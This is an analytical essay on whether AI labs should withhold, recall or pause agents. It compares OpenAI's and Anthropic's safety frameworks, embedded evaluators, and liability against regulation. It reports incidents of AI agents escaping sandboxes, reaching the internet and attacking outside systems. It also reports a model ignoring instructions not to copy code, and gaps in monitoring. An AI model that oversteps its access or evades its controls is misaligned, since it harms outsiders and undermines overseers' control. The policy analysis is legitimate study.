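| AISI, a simulated attack on a company network | About 7 months |

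AISI considers its network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests and may partly reflect how well a model plans over a long task. AISI also did not tune the tests for the open models, so those models may be somewhat better than they appear.

AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten for most of 2025. But Epoch's estimate of the gap in general capabilities rose from around three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. It is therefore too early to say that open models are catching up in every area.

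These gaps measure the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. If a lab delays a model by three months and open-weight developers keep their pace, an open model could match it one to four months after the lab releases it. The wait could be longer if those developers learn partly from the outputs of released closed models, because the delay would then slow them too.

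Withholding a model can be valuable even if another company releases a comparable one a few months later. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and kept it from the public until June. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 attacked part of the Chrome browser almost as successfully as Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open ones look dangerous, but a gap of about four months is consistent with the independent figures. Software makers had those months to repair flaws before an uncontrolled model could find them.

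The availability of other labs' agents weakens the case for withholding one much more when the worry is that people will misuse it than when the worry is that it will overstep in ordinary work. A criminal who cannot get one lab's model will use another. But a travel agency whose agent might break into an airline's website is safer without that agent, unless the agency switches to one that behaves just as badly.

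A lab that withholds an agent cannot assume that its customers will choose something safer while they wait. Irregular, the security firm whose misconfigured tests led to several of this year's break-ins, tried the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 13 hacking scenarios. The model refused none and completed three, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the researchers told it not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Copying code is a minor violation, and the test does not show whether GLM-5.3 is more or less obedient than the models labs have withheld.

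### A worked example of a three-month delay

Suppose a lab can either release an agent now or spend three months trying to make it safer. The delay would cost $2 billion a month in lost benefits, or $6 billion in total. Releasing the agent now would carry a 2% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the harm, would be $10 billion.

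| Chance of the accident after the delay | Expected loss | Expected harm avoided | Net result after the $6 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 billion | $0 | −$6 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | $5 billion | −$1 billion |
| 0.8% | $4 billion | $6 billion | $0 |
| 0.5% | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |

The delay is worth its cost if it cuts the risk to a quarter, but not if it only halves it. The third premise therefore depends on what the lab does with the time. If the lab waits three months and then releases the same agent into an equally vulnerable world, the delay costs $6 billion and only postpones the risk.

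Releasing the agent only to vetted customers may be even better than a full delay. Suppose the lab did this for those three months, at a cost of $0.5 billion a month, and it halved the risk. The lab would spend $1.5 billion to avoid $5 billion of expected harm, a gain of $3.5 billion. The full delay in the table's last row reduces the risk further but gains only $1.5 billion.

The probabilities are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, has put the chance that AI destroys society at about 10%. According to Dina, Huang objected that the figure was not based on science or research. He is right that nobody has observed enough disasters of this kind to calculate a rate, but the same lack of data means nobody can be sure the risk is negligible. In the example, an initial risk of 0.2% would make the expected loss $1 billion,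 so a $6 billion delay would cost more than it could save. If the risk were 10%, halving it would reduce the expected loss by $25 billion.

The sum also leaves out whether a mistake can be undone. A lab that releases its agent too early cannot recover stolen medical records or bring back someone who died when a hospital's computers failed, whereas a lab that waits unnecessarily can still release its agent three months later. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back. On that view, the lab should perhaps wait even if waiting only halves the risk, because the shortfall of $1 billion is a modest premium against a loss of $500 billion.

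A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose the lab bears the whole cost of a delay, $6 billion, but courts would make it pay only a tenth of the damage from an accident, so that releasing the agent now would cost it an expected $1 billion. Waiting would then leave the lab worse off even if the delay removed the risk completely, though everyone else would be better off. The public may also lose less from waiting than the lab does, because customers who buy from a rival instead still have an agent, while the lab loses the revenue.

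The table leaves out the risk from the rival's agent. If that agent is as dangerous as the one the lab is holding back and does the same work for the same customers, the delay may not make the public any safer.

### The freedom to hold back

Labs can choose not to release a model, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Huang told Klein that it would be "completely in my ability" not to launch a product he thought was unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. The employees who signed the open letter reply that competition keeps a company from slowing down alone. Huang and those who want a law disagree mainly about whether that pressure makes the fourth premise false in practice.

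### Marcus's call for a recall

The four premises concern an agent that is not yet on sale. Some people want more than a delayed release, and each stronger demand needs extra premises.

Marcus (2026) argued in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that nobody can trust the current generation of agents. He was writing on 10 October, after a New York Times report about incidents at Anthropic. He wants the agents off the market until the companies can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes", and thinks the government should already have imposed a temporary recall.

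David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, told Klein that a loss of control could do much more harm than a nuclear power station meltdown, and that the labs' internal controls are nowhere near what the world expects of a nuclear plant. Robinson is well placed to describe how OpenAI organises its safety work. He is less of an authority on how bad an accident could be, and says himself that he is a writer and not a scientist.

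Such evidence would justify a recall only if the agents on sale shared the faults seen in tests and their safeguards were too weak to make up for them. The comparison with brakes is weakest here. Carmakers recall cars whose brakes may fail in ordinary driving, whereas all nine incidents happened during training or testing, several of them with safeguards off. Customers' agents also have the protections that cut such attacks more than a hundredfold in OpenAI's experiments, though even a rate that low can mean many failures across millions of tasks.

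Withdrawing an agent must also do less harm than leaving it on sale. This is harder to show for a recall than for a delay, because businesses may already depend on the agent and would have to rearrange their work at short notice. However, withholding only the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, might have left customers who had to stay with GPT-5.6 Sol less safe, because Sol behaved worse than Astra in several of OpenAI's tests. Marcus's recall would avoid this problem by covering both models.

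Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. If a recall removed the agents that labs monitor, customers could replace them with open-weight agents that nobody monitors. To prevent this, a government would also have to ban businesses from running open-weight agents, and that ban would be much harder to enforce.

### Harm during tests and Huang's call to shut labs

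According to the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), Huang told Klein that a lab that cannot align its product should not ship it. Klein pointed out that the system in the Hugging Face attack had never been released. A rule about shipping does not cover harm that a system causes during a test.

The same argument can be applied to running tests. The lab then has to show that its sandbox will contain the agent, and the people at risk are still outsiders. The third premise changes most, because a test can reveal a dangerous fault before customers encounter it, and cancelling the test would lose that knowledge. In most cases the lab can keep this benefit and remove much of the risk by running the test without an internet connection, as AISI did with Zero Energy. So the argument usually supports improving a test's containment rather than cancelling the test, though it might support cancelling a product.

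Some tests might be impossible to contain. Huang was addressing this possibility when he talked about shutting the labs down. He meant only labs that say their models will get out whenever they test them and will damage the world, because the harm to humanity would be too great. If a lab knows what went wrong and still needs to fix it, he considers that an ordinary engineering problem. He added that Nvidia would close itself if it lost control of its own technology.

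His condition would justify an actual shutdown only if someone showed that no sandbox can hold the models and that escaped models would do enormous harm. The evidence so far does not show this. Zero Energy did no harm outside the simulation, though no one had told the models to break out of it. OpenAI's agents did escape, but through flaws that the company could identify and block.

It is less clear when Huang's condition would be met. OpenAI promised stronger network limits in August, but another of its agents reached the internet in September. A lab could go on like this for years, describing each escape as one more problem to solve, and it has strong reasons not to admit that containment is impossible. A more useful rule would set a trigger in advance, such as a second escape after the lab has declared the first one fixed, and would give someone outside the lab the power to act on it.

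### Stopping the training of new models

Some of the insiders who spoke to Axios in November wanted labs to stop training new models altogether. Unlike Huang, they would not wait for a lab to say it had lost control.

Some insiders have good reason to think the danger begins before release, since agents can escape during training and thieves can steal unreleased weights. But these risks justify ending training only if better sandboxes and security cannot reduce them to an acceptable level. Other insiders thought the problem could be fixed.

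Supporters of a stop also have to assume that safety research can make progress without new models. Some of it surely can. Researchers could spend years studying why today's agents break limits they have correctly described in their own reasoning. But each new generation has brought problems the previous one did not show, such as Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, and researchers can't study a problem before it appears.

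Finally, stopping has to make the world safer even if others carry on. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so if every American lab had stopped in early December 2026 and open-weight developers had kept their pace, they would catch up between April and July 2027. After that, the most capable models in the world could be available for anyone to download, with no way to switch them off. Stopping would also slow open-weight developers if they rely on American models to improve their own, but nobody knows by how much.

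## What a lab's own safety framework can and cannot guarantee

OpenAI and Anthropic judged the models they withheld in 2026 against standards they had written themselves. Labs publish the most important of these standards in safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a lab must have before it trains, uses or releases a model. The public can therefore see a lab's promises in advance, but the lab tests its own models, judges its own safeguards and can rewrite the promises.

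### From a named risk to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each risk. A model reaches "High" if it could make an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. In hacking, a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can invent and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

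OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and decides beforehand which scores would be a warning. Experts can then investigate further. The company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, but still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because somebody may later find a way to get more out of it.

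If a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also have those safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to sell the model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

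Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether a model is safe enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission. At both companies, the people who make this decision include people responsible for the model's commercial success.

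A lab can also amend its own framework. At Anthropic, the board must approve any change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect. The public may therefore learn of a weaker rule only on the day it starts to apply.

### How the frameworks differ

The table compares the latest versions that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published.

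| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Has a threshold for misaligned systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could commit sabotage | Has no tracked category for it, but a High or Critical model needs a report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Internal deployment | Must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones | Needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability |
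| Rivals' conduct | Promises to delay in two situations, which depend on how capable and how careful its rivals are | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Exceptions | The board and the trust must approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk from rivals' models | Management may reject the advisory group's recommendation |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and the company reserves its strictest governance for the threats these levels describe (Google DeepMind, 2025). It applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels, and explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

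OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives loss of control more prominence than the Preparedness Framework does, and assigns it its own risk tier. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival. But suppose the least careful of five labs releases a Critical model with almost no safeguards. If the first three conditions were met, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above that lab's level, even if the other three labs had kept theirs high.

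Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems and one concerns automated research. None is specifically about hacking, yet hacking ability was the main reason Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for months. A lab can be more careful than its framework requires, but outsiders cannot use the framework to hold it to that extra caution.

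### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI reported on 1 September that, in tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

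One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so the company had to use judgement to decide whether Astra met the definition. It decided that Astra did, which was the more cautious answer and meant stricter duties.

| What the framework provided for at Critical | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Announced on 7 August that it might have reached Critical, paused the Astra work that fell short of new security rules and continued some of the rest |
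| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently during development | Isolated its research environments, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its use with tools and required an alignment test before internal use |
| Reduce that risk sufficiently before release | Declared its safeguards sufficient on 1 September and began a restricted rollout on 3 September |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a rule) | Promised on 18 August to update the framework, then classified Astra under the 2025 version |

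Whether OpenAI complied with the first provision depends on when the duty to halt began. On a strict reading, it began on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out Critical, and covered all of Astra's development until a Critical standard existed. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that some Astra training was continuing under the new rules while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. On a looser reading, the duty began with the formal classification on 1 September, and OpenAI had its safeguards by then.

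The framework does not define the Critical standard or require OpenAI to publish it before work resumes. OpenAI wrote the standard during those weeks and then concluded that it had complied. The framework gives nobody outside OpenAI the authority to decide which reading is right.

It is just as hard to tell when a risk is "sufficiently" low. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, complained that OpenAI left it very unclear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse had to provide. Astra's refusals illustrate the problem. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once with probability

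1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts, so this isn't the chance that a criminal gets Astra to produce an attack. But the framework gives no figure that anyone could check the final risk against.

The classification did have consequences. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before deployment. AISI and Apollo Research both tested it, though Apollo had only three days. OpenAI also limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. The framework was not the only reason for this caution, because the company was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face.

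### The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features that labs' policies share. Anthropic used to have such a commitment. Its first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

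Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other labs don't. It publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, but calls them "not hard commitments".

Anthropic argued that the public faces the combined risk from all labs. If one lab paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the paused lab could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

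The argument that one lab's pause does little if its rivals continue is strongest for misuse. If Anthropic withholds a model that could help a criminal, and the criminal can get the same help from a rival, the pause protects few people. The argument is weaker for an agent that might break out of Anthropic's own sandbox, because pausing that agent's training prevents that escape whatever other labs do.

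Any lab can argue that it shouldn't pause because its competitors would continue. If five labs all reason this way, none of them pauses, even if all five would prefer to. A pledge matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic removed its pledge to pause with that situation in mind.

Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which pushes others to race too. He thinks the influence doesn't justify the racing, because he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

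Anthropic could always amend the early versions of its safety framework, so they never bound it permanently. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and in November it postponed training its next model although no pledge required it to. But the public cannot count on a company to pause voluntarily.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at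 least as good.

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. This may be the most likely case, since Amodei says leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Commercial pressure to release is also strongest then.

### When a model counts as highly capable

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI has automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind AI normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time.

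Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed this threshold, and an outsider can't tell from METR's estimate this autumn. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which seems to put it right at the threshold. But the estimate had a wide range and covered well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's definition covers capabilities in general. The definition also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, not with the previous year.

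Anthropic also changed its threshold in July, specifying that it would not count as crossed if AI greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic's reason, that progress might then not accelerate, is defensible if the danger is runaway acceleration, but the change means that AI could do far more of the research without triggering the extra duties.

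An earlier threshold, for automating entry-level research, had caused similar difficulty. Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's policy replaced the old system of thresholds. The current policy has no such threshold, though its threshold for misaligned systems covers some of the same danger.

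### What a written promise makes possible

A published rule gives outsiders a standard for judging a lab's conduct. In August, OpenAI said publicly that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff let the run continue about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

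A framework can also make a company record its own lapses. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days later than its three-month interval allowed, and that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. At the same time, it announced that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

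Employees can also make use of a lab's written promises. Anthropic's policy requires it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and let staff report breaches anonymously. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the resulting decisions were safe. Governments have built laws on these frameworks, and those laws can give a company's promises legal force.

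OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for choosing which risks to track. This supports Amodei's view that one lab's practice can influence another's, but a lab that copies a practice remains free to drop it.

### Dangers that a framework can name and still miss

OpenAI foresaw the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Its 2025 framework warned that a model skilled at hacking and able to work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. At the High level, the framework required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but the agents broke out during a test.

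OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Before July, it focused on internal deployment and frontier training, which the company considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved both tools and models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

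The definition of severe harm also excludes most of what went wrong this year, because none of the nine incidents came near thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers smaller harms, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. But a lab could satisfy every threshold in its framework and still sell an agent that occasionally breaks into someone else's database.

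A lab can change its own framework quickly. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. OpenAI changed its framework less often, and in August it found that it needed safeguards beyond those in the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dated from 2023. A framework that never changed would soon be useless, so requiring notice before a company weakens it might be a better protection than banning changes.

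A lab's own safety framework cannot bind its rivals. OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds on 30 November, but these could bind other labs only if someone enforced them, and OpenAI left open how enforcement would work and what role governments would play.

The company wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

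perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. Better models have lower scores. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that labs' perplexity scores are hard to compare and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because its internal code produced them.

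### Safety cases before training continues

Under the proposal OpenAI made in September, a lab would ideally write a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. The safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company". The lab divides the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states its assumptions. A reviewer can then check each step of the argument separately.

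OpenAI's safety case for the run of 20 September relied on isolation and monitoring, but once the isolation failed, someone or something also had to stop the run quickly. A reviewer might have found this weakness in advance by asking what would happen in the minutes after an alert.

The main advantage of a safety case over a capability threshold is that the lab has to explain why its safeguards are enough for a specific run, not just recognize that it needs stronger ones. After an incident, staff can also see which assumption failed and look for it in their other safety cases.

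Anthropic used to list the controls required at each level, but found this too rigid and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It recognises that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. In the long run, it wants third parties to judge whether labs' arguments are adequate.

For now, a lab both writes and approves its own safety case. This is a serious weakness because people who have spent months building a sandbox are not the best judges of whether it leaks. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved from there to customers. The company wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the group's review appears to be optional in some cases. Even if it were mandatory, the reviewers would still be OpenAI's own leaders.

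### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could provide an outside check. OpenAI has chosen Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for this role. According to ITPro, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Depending on the task, the four can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

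Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and the other on OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models and whether it could detect such behaviour. thezvi notes that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee has told Apollo, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The public could then learn of the refusal even if the information itself remained secret.

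The rules on conversations are stricter than "employee-level access" suggests. According to HeadTopics, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

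METR, SecureBio and Accenture have begun work at Anthropic. The company's policy also provides for external review of its regular risk reports. Anthropic must ask the reviewers to publish their comments and may restrict what they write only to protect confidential information. But it has to commission a review only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it.

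Neither company has announced that an embedded evaluator can stop a release. Evaluators can still influence a release by convincing staff that a safeguard does not work, or by publishing a finding that would embarrass the company if it went ahead. If Apollo reported that OpenAI's models had tried to get around their controls and that monitoring had missed it, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI does not have to wait for the reports before it releases another model, and Apollo's four months will run until mid-March 2027 if they began when it signed in mid-November.

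## The argument that no new regulation is needed

A lab's safety framework binds only the lab that wrote it, and that lab can rewrite it. Huang doesn't think this requires new law, because companies already answer to their customers and to the courts. In September 2026, he made this argument at Dreamforce, to CBS News a few days later, and in his interview with Ezra Klein.

### Huang's reasons

Huang argues that a chief executive who thinks a product is unsafe can decline to launch it. "These are companies with agency," he told Klein, as Tom's Hardware reports. He doesn't accept that the American public is pushing anyone to launch untested products.

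Executives also have selfish reasons to be careful. A company that sells unsafe products loses customers, and one that causes harm may face civil or even criminal liability. Huang called the scale of that liability "incredible" and therefore sees no need for a new statute. He told Klein, "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it."

Huang's last reason is that AI is hardware and software that people have built, not an alien mind, according to Origo's *Nem látja a világvégét a mesterséges intelligencia miatt az Nvidia vezére* (2026), a Hungarian report on the Dreamforce speech. He considers safety a problem for engineers, not lawyers, and thinks companies can move as fast as possible and still make safe products.

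Huang accepts some outside control, including auditors for the labs and road safety rules for robotaxis, but he objects to new laws written specifically for AI.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 is 0%, and that the industry should go as fast as it can. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, calls this the opposite of his earlier advice that companies should pause if they feel out of control. The two statements are consistent if he means that companies should move fast unless they lose control. He combined the two at Dreamforce, where he told companies to run fast but added, "if at any time you feel it's not in control, take a pause" (Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*).

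Containment is an engineering problem, but that does little to show that new regulation is unnecessary. Engineers have to fix a faulty sandbox, and someone has to pay them and delay the release until they finish. Aircraft safety is an engineering problem too, and governments still certify aircraft. The argument against new regulation therefore depends on whether executives, customers and courts give a lab enough reason to wait.

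### The employees' letter

Klein replied to Huang by citing "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter from lab employees. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its signers include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026).

The signers write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need more time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. The Decoder points out that they are asking for the ability to slow down if necessary, not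 for a pause.

The letter is a less direct reply to Huang than it may seem, because he was talking about products and the signers were talking about the speed of research. A lab could refuse to sell an agent and still use it to build the next one. But a lab that delays a product also gives its rivals time, so the same competitive pressure probably applies to both product releases and research.

The letter also doesn't show what most employees think. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints a count from the first evening in which the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn. The letter carries weight mainly because some of the people who set the pace at these companies signed it, saying that they can't safely slow down alone.

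They also have an interest in saying so. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied much as Huang later did: "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

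Huang, Sinofsky and the signers may all be right, but a lab's freedom to withhold an agent doesn't show how often it will do so. A shopkeeper who is free to close on Sundays loses trade every week if the shop across the road stays open, and she may eventually start opening too.

### Two labs and a dangerous agent

Axios compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose Lab A and Lab B each have an agent they cannot reliably contain and must decide whether to release or withhold it. In the table, the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

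| | Lab B holds back | Lab B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A ships** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

These invented numbers represent what each lab gains and exclude possible losses to the public. If both labs withhold their agents, neither takes the other's customers and each gets 3. If only one releases its agent, it takes customers from the other and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both release their agents, neither gains on the other and both risk an accident that would hurt their business, so each gets 2.

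Lab A doesn't know what Lab B will do. If B waits, A gets a payoff of 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting. Shipping is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore ship and get 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had waited.

Nobody forces either lab to ship, so the table is consistent with what Huang told Klein about agency. But good intentions may not be enough, because even if Lab A's chief executive would rather wait, she loses a point in the table by waiting, whatever her rival does.

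Real labs do not always behave like this. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months, while their rivals carried on. Either these companies accepted a loss or their payoffs differed from those in the table. For instance, an agent that acts without permission annoys paying customers, so shipping GPT-6.1 might have earned OpenAI less than waiting. Both decisions support Huang's argument, but two cases are too few to show that labs will hold back when more money is at stake.

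### How liability changes the choice

Huang's reply fits in the same table. Shipping a dangerous agent is worth less to a lab if it can expect to pay for the harm. The expected payment, *L*, is the amount the lab would have to pay after an accident multiplied by the chance that it has to pay.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − *L* |
| **Lab A ships** | 4 − *L*, 1 | 2 − *L*, 2 − *L* |

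If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and 4 − *L* by shipping, so it does better by holding back when *L* is above 1. If B ships, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 − *L* by shipping, so the threshold is the same. With an expected liability of 1.5, for example, holding back gets A 3 instead of 2.5 in the first case and 1 instead of 0.5 in the second. Each lab then holds back out of self-interest, without an agreement, a regulator or any concern for the public.

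Losing customers lowers a careless lab's payoff, just as liability does. If lost customers would reduce it by half a point, the courts need to reduce it by only slightly more than another half. Huang's position is therefore coherent, because liability and the market can remove the dilemma if a careless lab loses more from the two together than it gains by shipping.

The lab makes this calculation using its own estimate of the risk. If its executives think the chance of a disaster is 1%, the threat of a lawsuit may strongly influence their decision. If they agree with Huang that the chance is zero, they expect to pay nothing, however severe the law is. A court can correct their mistake only after the harm has occurred.

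### Harm too large for a company to pay

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out when liability works better than regulation. Under liability, a company decides how careful to be and pays if it causes harm, while under regulation the government sets a standard of care beforehand.

Two of the four considerations Shavell identified favour liability over regulation. Companies often know more than a regulator about the risks of what they do and the cost of reducing them, so a regulator may demand too much or too little. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only when someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful companies too.

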